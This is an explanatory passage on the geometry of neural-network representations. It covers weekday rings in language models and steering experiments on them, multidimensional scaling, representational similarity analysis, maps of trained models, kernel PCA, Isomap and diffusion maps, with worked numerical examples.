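A ring of months or weekdays could also be a by-product of how people write. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, began with word embedding models such as word2vec. These older and simpler models give each word one fixed vector, and they learn only from which words appear near each other. For words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that they appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The matrix that matters is approximately

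Mᵢⱼ = log( Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ) )

Each entry of the matrix M is zero for a pair of unrelated words and positive for a pair that tends to appear together. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec-like models learn the leading eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the geometry of the word vectors follows from M.

Now assume that the co-occurrence of two weekdays depends only on the interval between them, so that Monday goes with Tuesday exactly as often as Saturday goes with Sunday, once the frequencies of the separate words are taken into account. The seven-by-seven block of M for the weekdays then has the same row throughout, moved one place to the right each time. Such a matrix is circulant. With made-up values of 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart, the row for Monday is

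1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6

To find the eigenvectors, number the days j = 0 to 6 and multiply the matrix by the list cos(2πkj/7). In every row, the days m places before and m places after the current one have the same weight, and the cosine identity from the random walk combines them into a multiple of the current day's cosine. The list is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

λₖ = 1 + 1.2 cos(2πk/7) + 0.6 cos(4πk/7) + 0.2 cos(6πk/7)

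The list of sines has the same eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors come in pairs. The exception is k = 0, which gives a constant list that PCA removes by subtracting the average.

| Cycles per week (k) | Eigenvalue | Share of variance for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 72 per cent |
| 2 | 0.32 | 16 per cent |
| 3 | 0.25 | 12 per cent |

The first two components give day j the coordinates cos(2πj/7) and sin(2πj/7), multiplied by the same constant, so the days lie on a perfect circle in calendar order, 51.4 degrees apart. Changing the values in the row would change only the eigenvalues, not the eigenvectors. If days three apart co-occurred most, k = 2 could come first, and the days would still form a circle, but with days three apart next to each other. The calendar order of a ring therefore shows that neighbouring days tend to appear together in text. The calculation doesn't involve adding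 days or use any concept of a week.

For sequences with two ends, such as years or numbers, Karkada and colleagues derived open curves similar to those of the random walk. They assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the interval between two items, which fits the data for years and months well. Slow waves again account for the most variance, and faster ones add ripples. The theory also predicts that a linear model can decode the year from a few of these waves, so being able to decode a date linearly is not separate evidence of a deeper understanding of time.

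The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model. To test how far the result depends on months appearing together, the researchers took the co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia and deleted every entry for a pair of months, which mimics a text in which no two months ever share a context. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left May out of the plot; the word has other meanings.)

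The ring survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In Karkada and colleagues' model, the eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion changes only 144 entries, so its effect on the leading eigenvectors vanishes as the vocabulary grows.

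The test involved editing a matrix, not retraining a language model, so for large networks the argument depends on how well the shapes match. Networks also do more than reproduce these statistics. When a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, the months' activations become more circular from layer to layer, which could not happen if each word had a fixed vector.

A ring that comes from word statistics may still be useful to the network, but researchers disagree on this even when they cite the same work. Karkada and colleagues list a 2026 study of Llama by Feucht and colleagues among the examples of models that use wave-like structure for addition. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that a model can represent a cycle as a circle without computing with the circle. The study's subtitle, "Llama uses base-10 addition to reason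 about cyclic concepts", favours Gupta and colleagues' reading.

### Is the weekday ring continuous?

The weekday ring became the standard example of a curved representation after Engels and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper. According to Gupta and colleagues, Engels's team also found that phrases for early times of day move a weekday's activation towards the previous day, and phrases for late times move it towards the next. This suggested that the ring represents time continuously, with Monday evening somewhere between Monday and Tuesday.

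*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* seemed to strengthen the case. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B arithmetic questions about weekdays and averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids and moved the activation along it in 50 steps. The model's probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they instead moved the activation in a straight line between two centroids, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

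They also found a ring in the model's outputs. When the model gives Friday a fairly high probability, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday, so the seven typical output distributions also form a loop. Steering along the curve kept the outputs close to this loop, with an average deviation of 0.34 on their scale, against 0.93 for straight lines. The results for months were almost the same (0.36 against 1.09). The comparison is a good reason to follow the curve when steering. But it does not establish that the points between two days represent anything in the model, because layer 28 is so close to the output that a blend of two activations may just become a blend of two answers.

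Gupta and colleagues therefore intervened much earlier. They used the same kind of curve but steered at layer 2, at the weekday's own token, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." If c is the centroid for the day in the sentence and s is a point on the fitted curve, then

new activation = old activation + s − c

As s moved around the ring at constant speed, the layer-28 activation at the end of the sentence and the model's predictions there barely changed while s was near a weekday, then changed quickly on the way to the next. This pattern looks like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at the weekday's token in layer 2 produced the same pattern with the arithmetic questions. Steering near the answer at layer 28 gave a smooth change, as in the earlier study, so the two sets of results are compatible.

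They also measured how strongly the layer-28 activation responds to tiny changes at layer 2, at points on the ring as well as inside and outside it. The sensitivity has seven minima, one at each weekday, which extend inwards and outwards like spokes. Earlier work had found that the activations a network normally produces tend to lie in regions of lower sensitivity than activations it never produces. This suggests that the network normally produces activations near the weekdays but not on the arcs between them.

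The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the change. For changes along the ring, sensitivity was 3.7 times as high between days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral-7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For changes in all directions combined, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, so GPT-2 XL shows no spokes on this measure. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity identifies normal activations. Some unevenness is also to be expected at layer 2, because it is close to the input, where the weekday token is always one of seven.

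The seven steps might also come from the output vocabulary, which has tokens for "Monday" and "Tuesday" but nothing in between. To reduce this risk, the researchers chose sentences in which the seven weekdays have only 2 per cent of the probability at the point where they read the model's predictions, against 74 per cent in the arithmetic questions. They also removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output and recomputed the changes. The overall signal fell substantially, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens that showed the seven-peak pattern most clearly were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random tokens were. The weekday tokens therefore strengthen the pattern but don't fully explain it.

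### What might lie between two days?

If the arcs between the days have a meaning, some inputs should land on them, most obviously those that specify a time of day. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and ran PCA on the activations at the weekday. The first component mostly followed the hour, while the ring of days lay in the second and third. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) was outside the plane of the ring.

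The remainder moved activations in the direction Engels and colleagues had described, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

A steering test then checked whether the model uses these small shifts. The prompts stopped just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the weekday's activation halfway round the ring to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along the direction that separates "late" from "early" outside the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model has a usable representation of the time of day, but it lies outside the ring.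 This is probably the strongest result in the study, because it compares two interventions of equal size on the same prompts.

Uncertainty is another candidate, since a model that is uncertain between Monday and Wednesday might place its activation between them. The researchers wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly each favoured one day. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre of the ring but stayed near the spoke of one day or the other. For days two or three apart, they formed two separate clusters. The spokes of adjacent days are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly, so the test is least informative about the arcs between adjacent days, which are the ones in question.

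The researchers also searched ordinary text for meanings that nobody had thought to test. They took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, from 574,217 web documents. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and studied the other 32,799. At first, the activations seemed to fill the gaps, because an activation was typically 0.65 ring radii from its own day's centroid, while neighbouring centroids were 0.90 radii apart.

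Most of this scatter was unrelated to the choice of day. For every excerpt, the researchers replaced the final weekday with each of the other six and averaged the seven activations. Subtracting that average reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and left seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had shifted all seven days together without rotating the ring. A researcher who plotted only the original activations could easily have mistaken this shift for a filled ring.

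This test reads the activation only at the weekday's own token, where the input is always one of seven words, so we should expect clusters. The model might combine two days at a later token if a text describes, for example, the night between Friday and Saturday. But at later tokens the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size, and the day becomes hard to read from the activation. The experiments make it unlikely that the arcs encode time of day or much else at the weekday's token, but they cannot exclude a continuous representation elsewhere in the network.

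### Evidence for a continuous quantity

Weekdays are a hard case for continuity because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work, but the standard they propose applies to any curve. Intermediate activations should occur naturally, and moving an activation to an intermediate point should change the network's behaviour as an intermediate value would.

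With many labels, the first condition is easy to test. Researchers can leave some values out, fit the curve to the rest, and check whether the omitted values fall where they should, as Berdnikov and Liokumovich did with stars held out of their regression. Testing the second condition requires steering, preferably some distance before the output, for the reason the weekday experiments showed.

The nuclear-physics networks of Kitouni and colleagues come close to meeting both. The researchers trained small networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors for these numbers formed a helix in the leading components. The researchers knew that PCA can produce phantom oscillations, so they looked for signs that the helix was real. The components separated even numbers from odd ones, which smoothness alone would not produce, and a fairly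 small number of components recovered most of the network's accuracy.

Training the network on different tasks was a better control. The helix appeared when the network had to predict binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together, and never when it learned only other properties. The proton and neutron numbers were the same each time, so their order alone cannot explain the shape. The researchers then fitted a helix to the vectors and changed its dimensions. Stretching it along its axis shifted all the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it made the predicted energy fall off more sharply on either side of the most stable nuclei. The network's predictions therefore depend on the shape of the curve, which no plot could have shown. The vectors are still separate points, though, because proton numbers are whole numbers.

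The manifold-steering study examined a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position is continuous, and the network's activations followed a curve as it changed. When the researchers moved an activation along this curve, the decoded pictures showed the car travelling smoothly up the hill. Moving it in a straight line between the same endpoints produced a blurred car that suddenly jumped. These pictures are stronger evidence than the study's probabilities for the car's position, because the study calculated those from distances to points on the curve itself.

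That curve is closed, even though the valley has two separate ends. The wall at one end and the goal at the other both look distinctive, and the network gives them similar activations. A ring therefore doesn't prove that the underlying quantity is cyclic, even when the network represents that quantity continuously.

A network that passes all these tests may still build its curve from simpler parts. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that an activation is a sum in which each active feature adds its own fixed direction, scaled by how active it is. This is exactly the kind of sum that a sparse autoencoder is trained to find. They argue that a curve can arise purely because certain features tend to be active together, even if their directions are unrelated.

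Suppose a feature for January is strongest in the middle of the month and fades through late December and early February, and the other months have similar features. Each date then shares active features with nearby dates and none with distant ones. If the features' directions are at right angles to each other, the similarity between two dates depends only on how far apart they are. The similarity matrix is therefore circulant, and the PCA plot shows a ring even though no single feature represents the time of year.

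Peng and colleagues tested the idea on the 366 dates of a leap year, written as a month and a day. They picked 12 month-related features from the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of Google's gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns whole texts into vectors. They then ran PCA on the 12 activity levels, without using the features' directions, and reproduced the curved arrangement of the dates. Another set of features did the same for colours. This shows that such an explanation is possible, but the researchers chose the features by inspection and did not examine the residual stream of a language model. It is also unknown whether a network with such features responds to them one at a time or to the position on the ring that they jointly define.

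## What can be mapped from distances or similarities alone?

PCA starts from activations, which must all lie in the same feature space. This rules out some comparisons, because two networks may have layers of different widths, a brain region has neurons instead of numbered axes, and people's ratings of how alike two pictures look provide no coordinates. In each case, researchers can still measure the distance between any two items. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a table of these distances into a map. Kernel PCA works from a table of similarities and can separate some shapes that ordinary PCA cannot.

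### Classical MDS

Suppose that n activations z₁, …, zₙ are centred on the origin, and that we know only the distances dᵢⱼ between them. The squared distances contain the missing information, because

dᵢⱼ² = zᵢ·zᵢ + zⱼ·zⱼ − 2 zᵢ·zⱼ

The first term is the same all along row i of the table, and the second is the same all down column j. Centring the rows and columns removes both, and multiplying by −½ leaves the inner products zᵢ·zⱼ. In matrix form,

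B = −½ J D⁽²⁾ J

where D⁽²⁾ is the table of squared distances and J is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry. For a single entry, this means subtracting the row average and the column average, adding back the average of the whole table, and multiplying by −½. Classical MDS then finds the eigenvectors of B and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The results are the coordinates on the map.

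Take four items, P, Q, R and S, with these squared distances:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Q | 16 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| R | 20 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| S | 4 | 20 | 16 | 0 |

Every row, every column and the whole table average 10, so centring subtracts 10 from each entry. After multiplying by −½, the row for P is 5, −3, −5, 3. The vectors (1, −1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) are eigenvectors of B, with eigenvalues 16 and 4, and the other two eigenvalues are zero. Scaling these two eigenvectors to length 1 and multiplying them by 4 and 2, the square roots of their eigenvalues, puts P at (2, 1), Q at (−2, 1), R at (−2, −1) and S at (2, −1). These points are the corners of a rectangle with sides of 4 and 2, which reproduces all six distances.

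PCA on the same four points would give the same picture, with 80 per cent of the variance on the first component. This always happens when the distances are Euclidean, because B is then ZZᵀ. If ZZᵀu = λu, multiplying both sides by Zᵀ gives

ZᵀZ(Zᵀu) = λ(Zᵀu)

So Zᵀu is an eigenvector of ZᵀZ and therefore points along a principal component. The activations' coordinates along that component are √λ·u, the same ones that MDS uses. MDS loses only the map's position and orientation in the feature space. For a researcher who has the activations and wants Euclidean distances, the only advantage of classical MDS is therefore a smaller matrix when there are fewer activations than axes.

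The method becomes useful when the distances come from a source other than known coordinates, but then an exact map may not exist. *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (2019) gives an example in which a fourth point would have to lie at the midpoint of all three sides of a triangle. If the sides have length 2, the fourth point is at distance 1 from every corner. Road distances between three villages and the crossroads that connects them can have these values. But B has the eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and −0.25, and the negative eigenvalue has no real square root, so these distances have no exact map.

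*Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms* (2026) starts from a theorem of Young, Householder and Schoenberg that the distances are Euclidean exactly when B has no negative eigenvalues. Classical MDS discards any negative eigenvalues. In the example, it therefore places the fourth point at the centre of an equilateral triangle, 1.15 from each corner instead of 1. The discarded dimension would have corrected the error by subtracting 1/3 from each of these squared distances.

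### Stress, and maps that use only the order of the distances

Classical MDS finds the map whose inner products are closest to those in B, which is not quite the same as getting the distances right. Metric MDS works on the distances directly. If δᵢⱼ are the measured dissimilarities and dᵢⱼ the distances on the map, a common measure of the error is

stress = √[ Σ(δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ² ]

with both sums taken over all pairs. There is no formula for the best map. The algorithm begins with some arrangement of the points and moves them step by step to lower the stress, so different starting arrangements can lead to different maps. For four points that should all be at distance 1 from each other, a square with sides of 0.88 and diagonals of 1.24 has a stress of 0.17.

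Some dissimilarities are only good for ranking. A person who rates one pair of pictures 6 and another pair 3 probably doesn't mean that the first pair is twice as different. Non-metric MDS, which Roger Shepard and Joseph Kruskal developed in the 1960s, therefore replaces δᵢⱼ in the numerator with f(δᵢⱼ), where f can be any function that never decreases. The algorithm alternates between finding the f that best fits the current map and moving the points to fit f.

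This freedom can produce clusters that look far more distinct than they are. Suppose two groups of activations have dissimilarities of 0.80 to 0.85 within each group and 0.90 to 0.95 between the groups. The groups are barely separate, but f can send everything below 0.87 to 0 and everything above it to 1. A map that shrinks each group to a single dot then has a stress of exactly zero. A non-metric map with very tight clusters and almost no stress may have this problem. Plotting the map distances against the original dissimilarities would reveal it, because the points would form a step.

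### Maps of pictures in the brain

Neuroscientists adopted these methods to compare systems whose units do not correspond. *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) is the standard example. It compared how the two species represent the same 92 pictures of objects in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. The data came from recordings of 674 single neurons in two monkeys and from brain scans of four people, with 316 small volumes of tissue per person. No neuron in a monkey corresponds to any volume in a person's scan.

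The researchers therefore compared pictures only within a species. For each pair of pictures, they correlated the two response patterns and took 1 − r as the dissimilarity. This gave a 92-by-92 table for each species, called a representational dissimilarity matrix. The two tables have the same rows and columns, so the researchers could correlate their entries directly. *Representational geometry* recommends the approach for this reason, and it works just as well for comparing a brain region with a network layer, or layers of two networks.

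The dissimilarities in the two species had a correlation of 0.49. Categories that both species separate explain only part of this, since the correlation was still 0.51 among pairs of animate things and 0.20 among pairs of inanimate objects. The two least consistent pictures were of an aubergine and the back of a person's head, which were also the only two the human subjects had called ambiguous.

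Metric MDS produced one map for each species. Both maps separated animate from inanimate things, and faces from bodies, although the algorithm had no information about categories. Distances on the flat maps correlated with the original dissimilarities at 0.67 for the monkey and 0.78 for the human. A linear fit to the map distances therefore accounts for about 45 and 61 per cent of the variance in the dissimilarities, so the maps left out much of the structure.

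Kriegeskorte and colleagues were careful about inferring separate categories from the maps, because faces might fill one region and bodies the next even if the responses formed a single continuous cloud. For better evidence, they turned to the full dissimilarity matrix. On average, pairs that crossed the animate-inanimate boundary ranked 36 percentile points higher in dissimilarity than pairs that did not, compared with 7 points or fewer in an early visual area. A hierarchical clustering algorithm also recovered most of the categories, although such an algorithm always produces groups of some kind.

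If each response pattern is centred and rescaled to length 1, the squared distance between two patterns is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. So 1 − r is already a squared distance, up to a factor of 2. Classical MDS squares its input distances, so using 1 − r as the input squares it a second time and stretches the largest differences.

### Maps in which each point is a network

A point on a map can also stand for a whole network. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained 2,296 configurations of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The configurations differed in architecture, size, training algorithm, regularization, data augmentation and random starting weights. The researchers saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407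 models to compare.

Weights cannot be compared across architectures, but predictions can. Every model assigns ten probabilities to each of the 50,000 training images, and since the ten must add up to 1, a model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. For models u and v with probabilities p and q, the distance was

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √( pₙ(c) qₙ(c) )

where n runs over the N images and c over the classes. This is the Bhattacharyya distance per image. The inner sum is 1 if the two models agree exactly on an image and smaller if they do not. With two classes, a model that says 50–50 and one that says 90–10 have an overlap of 0.89 and a distance of 0.11.

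The logarithm avoids the problem with high-dimensional distances. Measures based on the total overlap multiply the overlaps for all the images. If the overlap is 0.99 on every image, the product over 50,000 images is about 10⁻²¹⁸, and any two models look completely different. Taking the logarithm and averaging instead gives a distance of 0.01, which still distinguishes this pair from others.

These distances are not Euclidean, so B has negative eigenvalues. Mao and colleagues kept them by using intensive PCA. *Visualizing probabilistic models* (Quinn, Clement and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method and applied it to models of the early universe. It treats d as a squared distance, centres the table as classical MDS does, and ranks the eigenvalues by absolute value. To calculate a squared distance on the map, it subtracts the squared differences along dimensions with negative eigenvalues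 instead of adding them. Including all the dimensions makes every distance exact, as the missing third did for the triangle.

The drawback is that distances on the map are easy to misread. The second dimension of the CIFAR-10 map has a negative eigenvalue, so two points can look far apart and still be close. Some well-trained models appear more than 4 units from the perfect classifier, although their actual distance from it is below 0.2.

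The first three dimensions accounted for 76 per cent of what the researchers call explained stress, and the first 50 for 98 per cent. On test images the figures were 63 and 95 per cent. A smaller experiment with 792 models trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, gave 84 and 96 per cent. Explained stress is neither a share of variance nor the stress that metric MDS minimizes. It is

1 − √( sum of squared eigenvalues left out / sum of all squared eigenvalues )

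so 76 per cent means that the first three eigenvalues account for 94 per cent of the sum of squares.

A single long random walk would score 92 per cent on three dimensions, by the eigenvalues worked out in the previous section. A more telling comparison is with 2,296 independent random walks from one starting point, which would score less than 0.1 per cent because each walk would need its own directions. The networks' weights behave somewhat like these independent walks. When Mao and colleagues ran PCA on the weights from several random starts, the share of the first few components fell in proportion to the number of starts. The predictions of thousands of networks, however, move in the same few directions.

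Architecture had the largest influence on a network's path through the map. The training algorithm came second, and regularization made little difference. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but got further along it in the same number of training steps. Networks first trained on random labels started far away but soon joined the usual path. Some models left it late in training, and many of these had used the Adam algorithm.

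Some of the agreement was bound to appear, because nearly all the networks start close to the same point, where every class is equally likely, and all are trained towards the same labels. Mao and colleagues rebuilt a similar map from only four points: that starting point, the perfect classifier, and two weighted averages of models early and late in training. They suggest that the networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last.

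Later work supports the idea that the task is responsible. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, found that linear models trace out a similar surface, and that a map built from linear models alone also shows the paths of deep networks quite faithfully. For linear regression, they explained why. Gradient descent shrinks the error along each principal direction of the inputs at a rate proportional to that direction's eigenvalue, and in real images, text and sound the eigenvalues fall steeply. Suppose the first eigenvalue is 1, each later one is 1/e times the one before, and the step size is 0.5. After 1,000 steps, the error in the first direction is effectively zero, while in the tenth it has fallen by only 6 per cent. Training therefore moves the predictions in only a few directions. The number of directions depends on the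 number of steps, how steeply the eigenvalues fall, and the size of the initial weights relative to those needed for the task. The flat map of CIFAR-10 training thus reveals less about deep networks than it first seemed to.

### Maps of language models

Researchers now draw such maps of language models, often without access to their activations. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes each model by the log-probabilities it assigns to a fixed set of texts. Some of its maps use a table of these values centred by both row and column, as MDS does with squared distances. This centring removes differences in how predictable the texts are overall. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) extends the method to replies to prompts and finds that the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families each occupy a coherent region.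 Its maps are drawn with t-SNE, however, so the distances between regions need separate checking.

A better test of a map is whether positions on it predict something that did not go into making it. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) applies classical MDS to models' answers and uses the coordinates to classify which models had particular data in their fine-tuning. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, predict benchmark scores. Their difficulty was that different models have often answered different questions. They therefore compared the answers to similar questions, giving more weight to pairs of questions that were more alike. If Aᵢⱼ is the resulting average similarity between the answers of models i and j, the squared distance is

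Dᵢⱼ² = Aᵢᵢ + Aⱼⱼ − 2Aᵢⱼ

Classical MDS turns these distances into coordinates, and a regression on the coordinates predicts the scores.

On 18 tasks and 93 models, with one answered question per task, predicting from the map gave an average error of 0.14, against 0.29 for scoring that one answer. With eight questions per task, scoring the answers did slightly better than the map (0.09 against 0.11), and combining the two was best at 0.07. On a second suite of 16 tasks and 45 models, the map had the lower error with both one question and eight. The positions carry information about ability, and they are most useful when there are few answers to score. The regression can use more than two dimensions, so these results don't depend on how the map looks.

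### Kernel PCA

The formula that Helm and colleagues use to turn similarities into distances also leads to kernel PCA. Ordinary PCA needs only the inner products between activations, because the eigenvectors of ZZᵀ give all the coordinates. Kernel PCA replaces each inner product xᵢ·xⱼ with another measure of similarity, k(xᵢ, xⱼ), called a kernel. A valid kernel is itself an inner product, but between transformed activations:

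k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)

The transformation φ may have a huge or even infinite number of outputs, but the method doesn't need to compute them. It fills an n-by-n matrix K with the kernel values, centres it as K̃ = JKJ, finds its eigenvectors, and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Centring is necessary because the transformed points may not average to zero, even if the original activations did. The result is PCA on the points φ(xᵢ), or equivalently classical MDS on the distances between them.

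Two concentric rings show what this achieves. Suppose that a layer outputs two numbers, and that its activations lie on rings of radius 1 and 3 around the origin, with equally many evenly spaced points on each. No straight line separates the rings. PCA merely returns the same picture, perhaps rotated. Now use the kernel (x·y)², which corresponds to

φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²)

At radius r and angle θ, and after a rotation of the three axes, the transformed point is

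(r²/√2) · (1, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)

The first of these coordinates depends only on the radius. It equals 0.71 on the inner ring and 6.36 on the outer one, so it separates the rings perfectly. But its variance is 8, while the other two coordinates each have a variance of 10.25. Like ordinary PCA, kernel PCA ranks components by variance rather than importance, so this coordinate comes third and a two-dimensional map would omit it. Changing the radii does not help, because with this kernel the two coordinates that vary with the angle always have more variance than the first.

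### The width of the kernel

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp( −|x − y|² / 2σ² )

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 with distance. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. If σ is much larger than all the distances, the kernel is approximately 1 − |x − y|²/2σ². Centring removes the 1 and leaves B/σ², so the method turns back into ordinary PCA. If σ is much smaller than all the distances, K is nearly the identity matrix. Every activation then resembles only itself, and all the transformed points are equally far apart, at a distance of √2. They form a regular simplex, the shape for which any flat map is arbitrary.

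Between these extremes, the order of the components depends on σ. For the two rings, we can calculate the eigenvalues exactly in the limit of many points. One component always takes one value on the inner ring and another on the outer ring, so it separates them. At σ = 3 this component is third, behind two that follow the angle. At σ = 1 it is first. At σ = 0.25 it is seventh, because the first six are waves around the inner ring, where the points are more crowded. These waves are sines and cosines because, as in the weekday example, evenly spaced points on a ring give a circulant matrix.

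So changing the width on the same data can make the rings merge, separate or disappear from the first two components. Choosing the width that separates them most clearly is reasonable only if a different set of activations then confirms the separation.

### Why kernel components are hard to trace back

An ordinary principal component has one weight for each number in the activation, so a researcher can inspect the weights or steer the network along the component. A kernel PCA component is a weighted sum of the transformed activations φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ), so it has one weight for each example in the data set and none for the individual numbers in an activation.

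Moving a point along such a component usually leads to a place that no activation maps to. With the Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) has length 1, because its squared length is k(x, x) = 1. If x and y differ, the point halfway between φ(x) and φ(y) has squared length (1 + k(x, y))/2, which is less than 1, so no activation maps to it. This makes kernel PCA awkward for steering, because one can only search for the activation whose transformed version comes closest to the moved point, and several may be equally close.

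### How simple does the task become from layer to layer?

Kernel PCA has been more useful for measuring representations than for mapping them. Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, used it to test the common belief that each layer makes a network's task simpler. They computed a Gaussian kernel matrix from the activations at every layer, kept the d leading components, and fitted a linear classifier to them. The more simply the classes are arranged, the faster the error e(d) should fall as d grows. Theory supports this use of d because the leading components contain most of the information about a label that varies smoothly with the input, while random label noise spreads evenly over all components.

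For every d, they tried three kernel widths, taken from the distribution of distances between activations, and kept the one with the lowest error. This also stopped differences in scale between layers from affecting the result. The procedure does not centre K, so the leading component mostly reflects what all the activations have in common, which gives the classifier a nearly constant term.

They compared three kinds of network on 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 small greyscale photographs, each set divided into ten classes. The first was a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The second had the same design but first learned to model the images without labels. The third was convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the whole image. They stopped training each network at an error of 2.5 per cent so that all of them performed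 equally well.

In all three networks, the error for a given number of components fell from layer to layer, as information about the class, at first spread over many components, moved into the leading ones. With ten components, the plain network had already separated the digits in its early layers, while the other two did more of the separation in later layers. On the photographs, the plain network improved little before its last layer, while the other two improved more gradually across their layers.

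Part of this result was inevitable. The last layer outputs class probabilities, and the researchers measured it on the training images, so a simple arrangement there follows almost directly from the low training error. Their second experiment avoids this problem. They trained the networks only to detect whether an image was upside down, then measured how simply the layers arranged the original ten classes, which had played no role in training. The arrangement did not improve at all in the plain network, but it did in the early layers of the other two, so the design or the earlier unlabelled training had led them to features that were useful beyond the task.

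*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) adapted this approach by replacing the count of components with a penalty on complex solutions. It used the resulting curves to compare deep networks with monkey IT cortex, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues had also studied. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) cites Montavon and colleagues as a similar starting point but measures how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at each layer. These probes became standard, partly because they need no kernel width. They measure something slightly different, though, because a probe can find information in any direction, however little variance that direction has.

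### Isomap and diffusion maps

Isomap, by Joshua Tenenbaum, Vin de Silva and John Langford, applies classical MDS to shortest-path distances. It connects each activation to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between two activations along the shortest path through these connections. The tips of a horseshoe are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve, and Isomap uses the longer distance. It can therefore unroll a bent curve or sheet whose folds PCA would flatten on top of each other.

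Distances along a manifold need not be Euclidean, even when measured without error. Four points evenly spaced around a ring have distances of 1 to their neighbours and 2 to the opposite point, and the centred matrix has an eigenvalue of −1. Users of Isomap then have the same choice as with classical MDS, and normally drop that dimension.

False shortcuts do more damage. Suppose 100 activations lie along a bent curve, one unit apart, and the two ends of the curve are 2 units from each other. If each activation is connected only to the next, the distance between the ends is 99 and Isomap draws a straight line. If a slightly more generous rule for choosing neighbours also connects the two ends, that distance falls to 2. The new connection also shortens the path between any two points more than 50 steps apart, which is 1,225 of the 4,950 pairs, or about a quarter. The line on the map becomes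 a ring, and a researcher might well conclude that the network represents something cyclic.

Using fewer neighbours makes shortcuts less likely but may break the graph into pieces with no path between them. The graph of the concentric rings would break up this way with any sensible number of neighbours, and Isomap would have to map each ring separately. High-dimensional noise makes both errors more common because it makes the distances to near and far points more similar. A shape that appears with 10 neighbours but not with 8 or 12 is therefore suspect.

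Diffusion maps, from Ronald Coifman and Stéphane Lafon (2006), consider all paths instead of only the shortest. The method starts with a Gaussian kernel matrix and divides each row by its sum. Every row then holds probabilities, which describe a random walker who usually steps from an activation to one of its near neighbours. If μₖ is an eigenvalue of this matrix and ψₖ its eigenvector, the coordinates after t steps are

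μₖᵗ · ψₖ

The method leaves out the first eigenvector because it is constant, much as centring removes the average in kernel PCA. Two activations are close on the full map if random walks starting from them are likely to be in the same places after t steps. A larger t shrinks the coordinates with small eigenvalues and leaves only the broad structure.

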